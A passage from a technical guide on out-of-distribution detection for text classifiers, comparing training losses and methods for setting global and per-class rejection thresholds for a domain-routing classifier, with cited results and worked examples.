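Suppose a text has a logit of 5 for law and logits of 1 and 0 for the other two classes, which gives law a softmax confidence of 0.98. If OpenMax estimates an 80 percent chance that the text is an outlier for law and adjusts only that class, 4 of the 5 points move to "unknown". The logits are then 1, 1 and 0 for the known classes and 4 for "unknown", which now has the highest probability, 0.89.

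DOC outscored OpenMax in every test with held-out classes, even with DOC's threshold fixed at 0.5. Both methods used convolutional networks, but the gap cannot be attributed to BCE alone because they differed in the score and the rejection rule as well as the training loss. Shu and colleagues also ran OpenMax with its default settings, noting that tuning them requires examples from unknown classes.

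A better test changes only the output and its loss. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, did this with identical network architectures, and Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, did it with a network that classifies apple leaf diseases. The table gives the AUROC of the highest class probability in both studies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

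| Training images | OOD images | Softmax | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Apple leaves | Cars | 48.2% | 75.1% |
| Apple leaves | Textures | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| Apple leaves | Flowers | 41.5% | 79.4% |

BCE did better than softmax in every row, by 0.2 to 38 percentage points. The largest gains came where softmax did worse than random guessing, ranking cars and flowers as more familiar than apple leaves. Even with BCE, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the leaves also accepted 75 percent of the flowers.

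A weak softmax baseline may also explain part of the gain on CIFAR-10. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 86.1 percent for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary softmax cross-entropy and tested against CIFAR-100. That is 13 points above the softmax result in Padhy and colleagues' test and slightly above their BCE result. The two tests used different networks and training settings, so these can matter as much as the choice of loss.

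The evidence on text is much less favourable to BCE. Padhy and colleagues trained BERT-Mini, a four-layer version of BERT, on the 150 intents of CLINC150. Accuracy was 90.2 percent with softmax and 90.7 percent with BCE, and calibration error was 0.079 and 0.078. They then mixed in out-of-scope sentences and measured accuracy among the texts above each confidence threshold, counting every accepted OOD text as an error. The BCE version separated known from OOD sentences poorly at high confidence, which is where a cautious developer would set the threshold. However, a threshold of 0.9 may not be equally strict for sigmoids and softmax, which weakens the comparison. AUROC would avoid that problem, but Padhy and colleagues report it only for images.

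Lin and Xu (2020), in *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System*, ran a more direct test on text. They compared DOC with a version that replaced the sigmoids with softmax but kept the same underlying classifier and DOC's method of computing thresholds. The data were requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS, 7 intents), questions about flights (ATIS, 18 intents) and telephone conversations (SwDA, 42 types of utterance). Lin and Xu trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes and treated the rest as unknown. The table shows the F1 score for the unknown class, averaged over ten runs, with the sigmoid version first.

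| Data | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 72.5 / 72.8 | 67.9 / 65.7 | 63.9 / 61.8 |
| ATIS | 61.6 / 63.6 | 63.8 / 63.3 | 37.7 / 39.7 |
| SwDA | 25.4 / 23.6 | 19.6 / 18.9 | 7.6 / 7.7 |

The sigmoid version did better in five of the nine settings and the softmax version in four, and sigmoids were ahead by only 0.3 points on average. Softmax with a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored just 6.2 on SNIPS with half of the classes known and 8.3 with three quarters known. Lin and Xu conclude that DOC's success may come from its thresholds rather than its sigmoids. Their earlier paper has almost the same figures for SNIPS and ATIS, so it does not independently confirm this.

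These networks are older and smaller than the encoders developers now fine-tune, and F1 at one threshold doesn't show how well each version ranks texts. Still, the direct comparison gives no reason to expect a consistent gain from BCE on text. A developer who already has a softmax classifier could reasonably improve its threshold before retraining it with another loss.

### Other losses against overconfidence

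Several other losses keep softmax but change the training objective. *Generative Cross-Entropy* compares six losses on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. They include focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right, and Brier loss, which penalises the squared difference between probabilities and targets. The choice of loss made little difference on these near-OOD images, with average AUROC ranging from 86.0 to 87.0 percent.

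**Distance-based losses** address open space more directly. Each class has a learned point in feature space, and its logit is the negative distance from the input to that point. Macêdo, Ren and Zanchettin (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine these logits with softmax in a loss called IsoMax and report better OOD detection with no drop in accuracy. Softmax still compares the classes only with each other, so a text far from all of them can get high confidence if it is somewhat closer to one than to the rest. Padhy and colleagues therefore also tried distances with separate sigmoids. They rescaled each sigmoid to 2 / (1 + exp(d)), which is 1 at a distance d of 0 and 0.09 at a distance of 3.

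On CLINC150, this version handled OOD sentences better across confidence thresholds and cut calibration error to 0.052, but its accuracy fell to 88.9 percent. Its AUROC was lower than ordinary softmax's in all four CIFAR comparisons. Padhy and colleagues explain that this version gives low confidence both to OOD images and to known images that it misclassifies. Rejecting both improves accuracy among the accepted images, but the low scores on known images reduce AUROC.

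**Margin losses** make each class more compact. *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019) uses one that compares only the angles between feature and weight vectors and requires the correct class to score higher than the others by a fixed margin. With half the SNIPS intents known, replacing softmax loss with this loss raised the F1 score for unknown intents from 69.4 to 84.1. On ATIS, where the intents are very similar, the gains were between 0.7 and 2.3 points. Both versions detected unknown intents by how isolated a text was among the training features, so the results don't show that margin loss would improve a confidence threshold.

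**Ranking losses** compare texts with each other. Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues (2023), in *SELFOOD*, trained BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related encoder, so that the softmax probability of a label is higher on texts with that label than on other texts. For a law text A and a finance text B, the loss for the label "law" is

SiLU(p(law | B) − p(law | A)), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)).

The loss is positive when B has the higher probability of law. Training then lowers p(law | B) and leaves p(law | A) out of the update, so it doesn't directly push the correct class's probability towards 1. Mekala and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: news, restaurant reviews and two kinds of questions. They used each in turn as the known data and each of the other three as OOD text. The method had a higher AUROC than ordinary cross-entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations with BERT and 8 of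 12 with RoBERTa.

This loss reduced BERT's classification accuracy from 97.4 to 0.3 percent on news topics and from 97.1 to 1.8 percent on general questions. Mekala and colleagues designed it for detection and say that the resulting model is a poor classifier. A router would need a second model to choose the chatbot, so the method is a separate OOD detector rather than a replacement for BCE.

None of these losses supplies the missing negative examples. Shah added them by giving the apple-leaf classifier a sixth sigmoid and training it on 1,600 unrelated images labelled as OOD. The OOD images in the final test came from other collections. The AUROC on flowers rose from 79.4 percent with BCE alone to 99.9 percent. When 95 percent of ID images were accepted, the share of flowers accepted fell from 75 to 0.1 percent.

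## Choosing one global threshold

The classifier needs a minimum confidence t, whichever loss it was trained with. A global threshold applies the same t to every predicted class. The common default is 0.5, but it has no special meaning for rejection.

With softmax, the top class's logit needs a larger lead over the others to reach a probability of 0.5 as the number of classes grows. If the other logits are equal, the required lead is 0.7 with three classes and 5.0 with 150. With two classes, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects nothing. Changing the softmax temperature can also move a text across the threshold. A sigmoid output of 0.5 means "as likely yes as no", but every "no" example in training came from another known class, not from out-of-distribution text.

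Detectors of machine-written text also compare a score with a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 has given uneven results. In tests in *DACTYL* (2025), detectors wrongly flagged between 0.09 and 91.41 percent of human texts at 0.5. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), one detector ranked local news texts almost perfectly (AUROC 99.5 percent), but 0.5 was a poor threshold because all its logits had shifted.

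DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with a second output that estimates whether the prediction is right. They chose a training setting that put the best threshold for this output at around 0.5. Other developers have to find the threshold from data, and the method depends on which data they have.

### In-distribution validation texts only

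A developer who has only ID texts can still set the false rejection rate, usually to 5 percent:

1. Run the classifier on validation texts that played no part in its training, and record each confidence.
2. Sort the confidences from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the list until it covers 95 percent of the texts, and use the last confidence reached as t.

Suppose the law, finance and health router gives twenty validation texts these confidences:

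0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.42.

Ninety-five percent of twenty is 19, and the nineteenth-highest confidence is 0.61. With t = 0.61, the router rejects only the text at 0.42. A threshold of 0.5 would also reject only that text, but 0.61 rejects more OOD text. If five OOD queries had confidences of 0.93, 0.72, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.35, a threshold of 0.61 would reject three of them and 0.5 would reject only one.

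Twenty texts are too few for a reliable threshold. On average, 2/21 of all ID texts score below the second-lowest of twenty, so the expected false rejection rate on new texts is 9.5 percent rather than 5. In 90 percent of samples of twenty, the true rate would be between 2 and 22 percent. With 1,000 validation texts, the expected rate is 5.1 percent and the 90 percent range is about 4 to 6 percent.

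This procedure doesn't limit the false acceptance rate, which could be, for example, 2 percent on football questions and 60 percent on questions about models that predict share prices. The developer can measure this rate only by testing the classifier on OOD text.

### The classifier's own errors as stand-ins

A developer with labelled validation texts also knows which ones the classifier gets wrong. DeVries and Taylor, who worked with images, used misclassified examples in place of OOD examples to choose a threshold. The threshold was meant to accept correctly classified images and reject misclassified ones. They computed the detection error, which is the average of the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate, at many thresholds and chose the threshold where it was lowest.

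Suppose the router misclassified the validation texts at 0.74, 0.61 and 0.42 and got the other 17 right. A threshold of 0.79 rejects all three errors and one correct prediction, the text at 0.68. The detection error is (1/17 + 0)/2, or 2.9 percent, and no other threshold does better. But the best threshold for separating all twenty texts from the five OOD queries is 0.74. Using the misclassified texts as stand-ins for OOD queries therefore gives a conservative threshold, one that is stricter than necessary.

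In all of DeVries and Taylor's tests, the threshold chosen using misclassified images was also higher than the best one for OOD images. This is probably because misclassified ID images still resemble the training data, so they get more confidence than most OOD images, and rejecting them takes a higher threshold. Using misclassified images instead of real OOD images raised the detection error only slightly. For three networks trained on small photographs, the error rose by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, from about 12 percent, with softmax confidence, and by 0.9 to 1.8 points with the learned confidence output.

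Misclassified validation texts may be poor stand-ins for OOD texts when choosing a text classifier's threshold. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup test, mean confidence was lower on misclassified posts than on posts about held-out topics, so a threshold that rejected most of the errors could still let many of the OOD posts through. An accurate classifier also makes few errors. If it is right 97 percent of the time, 1,000 validation texts supply only about 30 stand-ins.

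### Known classes held out

A developer can also simulate OOD text by leaving a known class out of training. For example, they can train the router on only law and finance, treat health questions as OOD, and repeat this with law and finance each left out separately. They then pick the threshold with the best average result and train the final router on all three classes.

Researchers often hold out classes to test a detector. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, left out one class at a time and averaged the results. In *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) also used held-out classes to tune thresholds, treating a quarter of the classes as unknown in two datasets that lack OOD texts.

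The threshold may not carry over to the final classifier because the number of classes has changed. If the top logit is 2 above each of the others, the softmax confidence is 0.88 with two classes but 0.79 with three, so a threshold from the two-class router would be too strict. Carrying over the rejection rate instead avoids part of this problem. If the best two-class threshold rejected 8 percent of ID validation texts, the developer can set the three-class threshold to reject 8 percent as well. With 150 classes, leaving out a few hardly changes the confidence scores.

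Held-out classes also differ from the OOD text that users will send. Two intents from the same banking collection are usually near-OOD to each other, so a threshold that separates them may be stricter than necessary for rejecting questions about football. Health questions are a poor substitute for near-OOD finance questions because they share little vocabulary with finance.

### An expected share of OOD text

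If developers have unlabelled queries from real use and a rough estimate of the share that is OOD, the simplest rule is to set t so that it rejects that share. With 1,000 queries and an estimate of 10 percent, t goes just above the 100 lowest confidence scores. If 300 of the queries are actually OOD, the rule accepts at least 200 of them, and if only 20 are, it rejects at least 80 ID queries. Developers can estimate the share by labelling a random sample of the queries.

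Hoffmann and colleagues use the expected share, which they call q, in a method named weakly supervised relevance feedback:

1. Compute an OOD score for every item.
2. Provisionally label the share q with the most OOD-like scores as OOD, and the rest as ID.
3. Train a second classifier on these labels to tell ID from OOD, and use its decisions.

The second classifier's predictions can differ from the provisional labels. If its only input were the OOD score, it would relearn the original cut-off, so any gain has to come from other information. Hoffmann and colleagues worked with citation graphs, in which each item is a research paper linked to the papers it cites. Their second classifier used each paper's features and links.

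The experiment compares the method, with q set to 0.1, to a fixed threshold of 0.1 on the OOD score. The table gives micro F1, which here is the share of papers correctly labelled as ID or OOD.

| Collection | Known and held-out classes together | Relevance feedback | Fixed threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.717 | 0.143 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 0.731 | 0.167 |
| PubMed | 3 | 0.451 | 0.333 |

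The fixed-threshold results are one seventh, one sixth and one third, exactly what a detector would score by calling every paper OOD. Relevance feedback therefore outperformed only a useless threshold. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried all thresholds, the best fixed one did better than relevance feedback, and on CiteSeer a threshold of 0.2 was enough. But finding such a threshold requires labelled OOD items, and relevance feedback was less sensitive to a poor setting.

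Relevance feedback and the fixed threshold had identical scores on two of three collections that grew over time, because both put every paper in the same category. Using the method for a text router would require replacing the graph model with one that reads text features, and these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### A required error rate

An organisation may require that no more than 5 percent of accepted texts go to the wrong chatbot. Picking the lowest threshold that meets the target on validation data isn't enough, because one of many candidates may meet it by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this problem with a statistical test for each candidate:

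1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, which are labelled ID texts that played no part in training.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration texts it accepts and how many of those the classifier gets wrong.
3. Compute a p-value, here the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5 percent.
4. Keep the candidates with small enough p-values, and choose the lowest threshold among them.

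When more candidate thresholds are tested, each needs a smaller p-value to pass. Rafe and Das applied the method to text decisions with 50 candidates and an allowed 10 percent chance of failure. They divided that 10 percent by 50 (a Bonferroni correction), so a candidate passed only if its p-value was at most 0.002.

A candidate threshold that accepts 400 calibration texts passes with 8 errors (p = 0.0017) but fails with 9 (p = 0.0042). Certifying a 5 percent error rate on 400 texts therefore requires an observed rate of 2 percent or less. Even a candidate with no errors must accept at least 122 texts to pass.

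Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less demanding procedure called fixed sequence testing. It tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. Because the order is set in advance, every test can use the full 10 percent, and a threshold that accepts 400 texts passes with up to 14 errors.

In either version, there is at least a 90 percent probability that the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most 5 percent. This holds for any classifier and any number of calibration texts. With a poor classifier, the threshold may have to reject most texts, or every candidate may fail.

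The guarantee requires new texts to come from the same distribution as the calibration texts, so it doesn't cover unseen OOD text. Suppose the router receives 900 ID and 100 OOD queries, and accepts 810 of the ID queries and 30 of the OOD queries. If 5 percent of the accepted ID queries go to the wrong chatbot, then about 70 of the 840 accepted queries are misrouted, or 8.4 percent, including all 30 OOD queries. Adding OOD examples to the calibration data would extend the guarantee only to OOD text of the same kind and in the same proportion.

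In an image experiment on OOD detection, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 ID calibration images to guarantee a false rejection rate of at most 5 percent. Their method rejected over 99 percent of test photographs from another collection, but that detection rate was not guaranteed. They used ODIN as the OOD score. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' experiment, ODIN accepted half of the house-number images at an ID acceptance rate of 95 percent.

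### Weighing the two errors by cost

The methods so far don't ask how harmful each error is. If p is the share of incoming texts that are OOD, the expected cost per text is

expected cost = (1 − p) × cost of a false rejection × false rejection rate + p × cost of a false acceptance × false acceptance rate.

Suppose a false rejection carries a penalty of 1 and a false acceptance a penalty of 5. The table gives the expected penalty for three thresholds, using made-up error rates.

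| Threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Cost if p = 5% | Cost if p = 10% | Cost if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4% | 45% | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.482 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 30% | 0.170 | 0.240 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 0.235 | 0.270 | 0.340 |

Each threshold is the best choice for one of the three OOD shares. The best threshold can therefore change even if the classifier stays the same, for example when a developer moves a router from a law firm's website to a general help page. The formula needs a false acceptance rate, which a developer without OOD examples has to estimate from substitute examples or held-out classes.

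The formula also leaves out ID texts that the router accepts but sends to the wrong chatbot. Chow's rule of 1970 accounts for these errors but not for OOD text. It sets the cost of a wrong class to 1 and the cost of a rejection to c. If the top class has a true probability P, accepting the text has an expected cost of 1 − P, so rejecting it is better when 1 − P exceeds c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes, with the classifier rejecting when P is at most 1 − c. If c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

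Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, combine the two cases. If a correct rejection of OOD text costs nothing, their optimal rule is to reject a text when

r + a × (p / (1 − p)) × g > c.

Here r is the probability that the predicted class is wrong if the text is ID, a is the loss from accepting an OOD text, and g is the text's probability among OOD texts divided by its probability among ID texts. Suppose c = 0.2, a = 1 and p = 0.1. A text with r = 0.05 and g = 1 scores 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16, which is below c, so the classifier should accept it. A text with the same r and g = 2 scores 0.27, so the classifier should reject it despite 95 percent confidence in the class. When p = 0, the middle term disappears and the rule becomes Chow's.

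A softmax threshold uses only an estimate of r and ignores g. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that, as a result, no fixed threshold matches the best rule in some cases. For example, a text might have a 90 percent chance of belonging to no known class, a 9.5 percent chance of being law, and a 0.25 percent chance each of being finance or health. If it does belong to a known class, the chance that it is law is 0.095/0.10, or 95 percent. Another text might have an 80 percent chance of being law, 10 percent finance, 5 percent health and 5 percent none of them. If it belongs to a known class, the chance that it is law is 0.80/0.95, or 84 percent. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the first text and rejects the second, although the first is far more likely to be OOD.

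Because costs can be hard to express in a single unit, Franc and colleagues offer two versions that use limits instead. The first sets a minimum ID acceptance rate and a maximum OOD acceptance rate, which doesn't require p. The second replaces the OOD limit with a minimum share of ID texts among all accepted texts. If the router accepts 90 percent of ID texts and 30 percent of OOD texts, that share is 96 percent when p = 0.1 and 75 percent when p = 0.5.

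### Strong rankings with failed thresholds

Khosla and Gangadharaiah tested whether scores with a high AUROC also give good decisions once someone has to choose the threshold. They fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa on seven intent and topic datasets and compared four scores. Two came from the logits: softmax confidence and energy. The other two measured distance in the encoder's features:

- Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a text to the nearest class's cluster of examples, adjusted for the cluster's spread.
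- Cosine similarity compares the direction of a text's features with those of each validation text and keeps the highest value.

They chose each threshold on validation data to maximise the sum of ID accuracy and OOD recall. The validation data included OOD texts, which many developers don't have. In the first set-up, they had also used the ID validation texts to tune the classifier. In the second, they used a random third of those texts only to choose the threshold.

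The table gives test-set results for three of the scores. For accuracy, rejection counts as one more class. The first accuracy figure is with the shared validation set and the second is with the separate one. The AUROC figures are with the shared set and barely differed with the separate one.

| Dataset | Softmax AUROC | Softmax accuracy | Cosine AUROC | Cosine accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis accuracy |
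|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.5 | 90.1 / 90.9 | 97.4 | 52.3 / 91.8 | 97.6 | 83.7 / 92.1 |
| ROSTD (12 assistant intents) | 89.1 | 87.0 / 87.1 | 99.5 | 69.3 / 96.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 / 96.9 |
| Banking, similar intents held out | 90.6 | 79.7 / 79.5 | 93.5 | 52.5 / 83.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 / 83.4 |
| CLINC banking domain | 93.5 | 86.8 / 88.2 | 96.0 | 77.7 / 90.7 | 96.6 | 75.4 / 91.0 |
| CLINC credit-card domain | 93.4 | 86.4 / 88.7 | 96.4 | 81.3 / 93.2 | 97.2 | 85.6 / 93.7 |
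| Banking, 75% of intents known | 86.7 | 82.2 / 81.6 | 89.9 | 36.3 / 83.6 | 90.6 | 44.3 / 83.7 |
| Stack Overflow, 75% of topics known | 90.0 | 83.1 / 83.4 | 91.9 | 39.9 / 84.9 | 91.9 | 71.8 / 84.9 |

Both distance scores ranked texts better than softmax confidence did on every dataset. But with the shared validation set, they had lower accuracy on every dataset except ROSTD, where Mahalanobis distance was still more accurate. The problem did not show up in validation. On the banking data with 75 percent of intents known, cosine similarity had an accuracy of 96.6 percent in validation and 36.3 percent on the test set.

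The thresholds were too strict for new ID texts. On CLINC150, no ID validation text had a Mahalanobis score below −3,000, but many ID test texts did. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted to the validation texts during tuning. For cosine similarity, the cause may be simpler. If the comparison set includes the text itself, the highest similarity is always 1, which would explain why this score had a perfect validation AUROC on all seven datasets.

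Setting aside a third of the ID validation texts fixed most of the problem. Mahalanobis distance then had the best accuracy of the four scores on six datasets and tied for the best on Stack Overflow, beating softmax confidence by 1.2 to 9.8 points. It also significantly outperformed ADB, which learns a separate boundary around each class, on four of the seven datasets and was competitive on the other three. The accuracy of softmax confidence changed by only −0.6 to +2.3 points between the two set-ups, and the results for energy were similar. This mistake therefore affects a confidence threshold less than a distance threshold, though using a separate set of validation texts is still safer.

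### Other ways the choice goes wrong

**Tuning the threshold on the test OOD data** makes a detector look better than it will be in use. Signs of this are a drop in performance on an OOD collection that wasn't used to choose the threshold, or a separate threshold for each test collection. In DeVries and Taylor's results for a classifier of house numbers, softmax confidence had an average detection error of 6.8 percent with the best threshold for each of five OOD image collections, and 7.2 percent with a single threshold for all five. The single threshold was also chosen on the test images. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) follows a stricter protocol, choosing one threshold on validation data and keeping it for two other collections.

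**Using training scores** sets the threshold too high, because the classifier is more confident on texts it was trained on. If 95 percent of the training texts scored at least 0.97, the threshold would be set at 0.97 and would reject 14 of the twenty validation texts listed earlier. A false rejection rate on new ID texts far above the 5 percent target is a sign of this mistake.

**Reusing a threshold after retraining** can reject too many texts or too few, since a new model may spread its confidences differently even if its accuracy is the same. A change in temperature is enough to cause this. With three classes, a threshold of 0.8 requires a logit lead of 4.8 at a temperature of 2.3 but only 2.1 at a temperature of 1. A hosted model can also change without the developer retraining anything. Rafe and Das specified version 1.13.0 of the hosted model Jev because the name for its latest version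 can point to a new model without notice. A jump in the share of queries rejected can reveal a changed model, but it can also come from a change in what users ask. Checking the false rejection rate on a fixed set of ID texts rules out that second cause.

The same can happen when the model stays fixed but the source of the texts changes. *DACTYL* considers a threshold meant to give a 5 percent false alarm rate on human texts. On a university's 75,000 student essays, the expected number of false alarms was about 11,708, or 15.6 percent.

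## Computing a separate threshold for each class

A global threshold that rejects 5 percent of in-distribution (ID) texts overall may reject 1 percent of health questions and 12 percent of finance questions, because classifiers tend to be more confident about some classes than others. Alternatively, each class can have its own threshold, so a text predicted as finance only has to reach the finance threshold.

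### A two-class example

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes, A and B. Its confidence on ID texts centres on 0.98 for A and 0.80 for B. All A texts score above 0.86, and 95 percent score at least 0.95. Of the B texts, 95 percent score at least 0.64, 90 percent at least 0.67 and 27 percent at least 0.86.

| Thresholds | A texts rejected | B texts rejected | OOD text assigned to A at 0.85 | OOD text assigned to B at 0.80 |
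|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 for both | 0% | 10% | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.86 for both | 0% | 73% | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.95 for A, 0.64 for B | 5% | 5% | Rejected | Accepted |

A score of 0.85 is unusually low for class A but ordinary for class B. Only separate thresholds reject the out-of-distribution (OOD) text assigned to A without also rejecting most of B's own texts. However, B's lower threshold accepts the OOD text assigned to B, which scores the same as a typical B text. A global threshold strict enough for A would reject it.

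The separate thresholds and the global threshold of 0.67 both reject 5 percent of ID texts overall. Switching from 0.67 to the separate thresholds rejects OOD texts assigned to A with confidence between 0.67 and 0.95, and accepts those assigned to B with confidence between 0.64 and 0.67. If 25 of 100 OOD texts fall in A's range and 5 in B's, the false acceptance rate drops by 20 percentage points. If 2 fall in A's range and 10 in B's, it rises by 8 points. ID validation texts aren't enough to determine which case applies.

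Separate thresholds also keep the false rejection rate steadier when the mix of classes changes. If B grows from half of the ID texts to 80 percent, the global threshold of 0.67 rejects 8 percent of ID texts instead of 5. The separate thresholds still reject 5 percent.

### DOC's Gaussian fit

Shu and colleagues compute DOC's thresholds from the training texts, one class at a time:

1. Collect the class's sigmoid output on every training text that belongs to it.
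2. Mirror each output p around 1 by adding a point at 2 − p. An output of 0.97 gets a partner at 1.03, which isn't a probability but completes a bell curve centred on 1.
3. Estimate the standard deviation s of the original and mirrored points together.
4. Set the threshold to max(0.5, 1 − 3s).

Since the mean is 1, s is the square root of the average of (1 − p)². For outputs of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, that average is 0.0006, so s is 0.024 and the threshold is 0.93.

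| Fit to the class's training texts | s | 1 − 3s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The worst-fitted class gets the lowest threshold. This keeps the classifier from rejecting many of that class's own texts, but it also makes the class the easiest for OOD text to enter. Any class with s above 1/6 gets a threshold of 0.5, so if the classifier fits every class that badly, the rule is the same as one global threshold.

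Three standard deviations is a common cut-off for outliers. If the outputs followed half a bell curve, only 0.27 percent of a class's texts would fall below it, far fewer than the 5 percent that developers often allow. Real outputs tend to pile up near 1 with a few far below, and those few can make s much larger. Suppose 99 of a class's 100 training texts have an output of 0.99 and one mislabelled text has 0.05. The threshold is 0.71, but without the mislabelled text it would be 0.97. If three of the 100 texts were mislabelled and had an output of 0.05, it would be 0.51.

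Outputs on training texts run high, which makes s too small, so it is safer to run the same four steps on validation texts.

The multiplier of 3 worked well in Shu and colleagues' experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues report that an earlier study on graph data with unequal class sizes found that changing the multiplier had no effect. One possible reason is that thresholds can't go below 0.5, so a larger multiplier doesn't change a threshold already at that minimum.

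When thresholds differ between classes, DOC can predict a class whose output is below that class's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.94 for law and 0.70 for finance, and a text gets sigmoid outputs of 0.90 for law and 0.75 for finance. DOC rejects a text only if every class's output is below its threshold, so it accepts this text because finance is above. It then predicts law, the class with the highest output. Comparing only the top class with its threshold would reject the text.

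### A 95 percent threshold within each predicted class

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the usual rule of accepting 95 percent of ID inputs and apply it to each predicted class separately. They worked with images, but the steps are the same for text:

1. Run the classifier on validation texts and record each text's predicted class and confidence.
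2. Group the texts by predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right.
3. In each group, set the threshold at the confidence that 95 percent of the texts reach.
4. Compare each new text's confidence with the threshold for its predicted class.

If the classifier predicts health for 200 validation texts, the threshold for health is the 190th-highest confidence among them. This rule works for any distribution of scores, and a single mislabelled text can move the threshold by only one place in the ranking. It also works with other scores, such as the top logit or energy, and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

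Guarrera and colleagues wanted false rejection rates to be similar across classes. With a single threshold on the top logit, set to accept 95 percent of ID images overall, a classifier with 1,000 classes accepted 72.9 percent of the images in its worst class and 100 percent in its best. They also wanted protection against label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class don't. In a simulation with ten classes and random proportions, the overall false rejection rate with a single threshold differed from 5 percent by about one percentage point. They consider this difference important because ID inputs usually make up most of what a system receives. An attacker could send many ID inputs from a class with a high false rejection rate to flood the system with false alarms.

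Grouping by predicted class only partly removes the effect of label shift, because each group also contains misclassified texts from other classes. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 texts each from A and B and assigns 980 of the A texts and 50 of the B texts to A. A's threshold rejects 2 percent of those A texts and 60 percent of those B texts, or about 5 percent of the group. If the mix changes to 200 A texts and 1,800 B texts, the group contains 196 A texts and 90 B texts, and the same threshold rejects about 20 percent of it. Most of these rejections are useful because they catch wrong predictions, but the group's false rejection rate has still risen from 5 percent to 20 percent.

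### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction gives each text a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, describes a version with a separate threshold for each class. This version is a special case of a method that Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005.

To use it, a developer groups the calibration texts by true class, not predicted class. Each text gets a score for how poorly it fits its class, such as 1 minus the probability of that class. For a class with n calibration texts and an allowed error rate α, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets the maximum score at the quantile

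(1 − α)(1 + 1/n).

A new text's label set contains every class whose score does not exceed that class's maximum. If no class qualifies, the set is empty and a router can reject the text. Guan and Tibshirani used the per-class version to detect outliers in 2022, according to *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023).

The factor 1 + 1/n corrects for small samples. With 20 calibration texts and α = 0.05, the quantile is 0.9975, so the threshold is the lowest probability that the classifier gave the correct class on any of the 20 texts. On average, 4.8 percent (1/21) of new texts from the class fall below it, compared with 9.5 percent under the plain 95 percent rule. With fewer than 19 texts, the quantile exceeds 1, so no cut-off can guarantee 5 percent and the classifier has to accept every text it assigns to the class.

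For the router, the guarantee means that at least 95 percent of new law questions will have law in their label sets. It holds under label shift because it applies to each true class separately. Like the other guarantees based on ID data, it doesn't limit how many OOD texts get through.

Grouping by true class can make the thresholds very low. Suppose 6 percent of finance questions get a finance probability below 0.02 because the classifier mistakes them for law questions. The finance threshold must then be below 0.02 to include finance in the sets of 95 percent of finance questions, and at that threshold many OOD texts will have finance in their sets too.

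*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a text classifier where this could happen. The classifier used BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to label sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. For acceptable sentences, the label sets contained the true label more often than required, but for unacceptable ones they never contained it once the allowed error rate exceeded 25 percent. A separate threshold for unacceptable sentences could correct this, but it would probably have to be very lenient because the classifier labelled only 26.8 percent of them correctly.

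### Adjusting for each class's average confidence

Tkachenko, Mueller and Northcutt, in *A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier*, change the probabilities instead of the thresholds. They give the example of an image classifier that is overconfident about bananas and underconfident about ten lizard classes that look alike. For each class k, they compute cₖ, the average probability of k among the training examples labelled k. A new text's probabilities then become

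p̃ₖ = (pₖ − cₖ + c_max) / Z,

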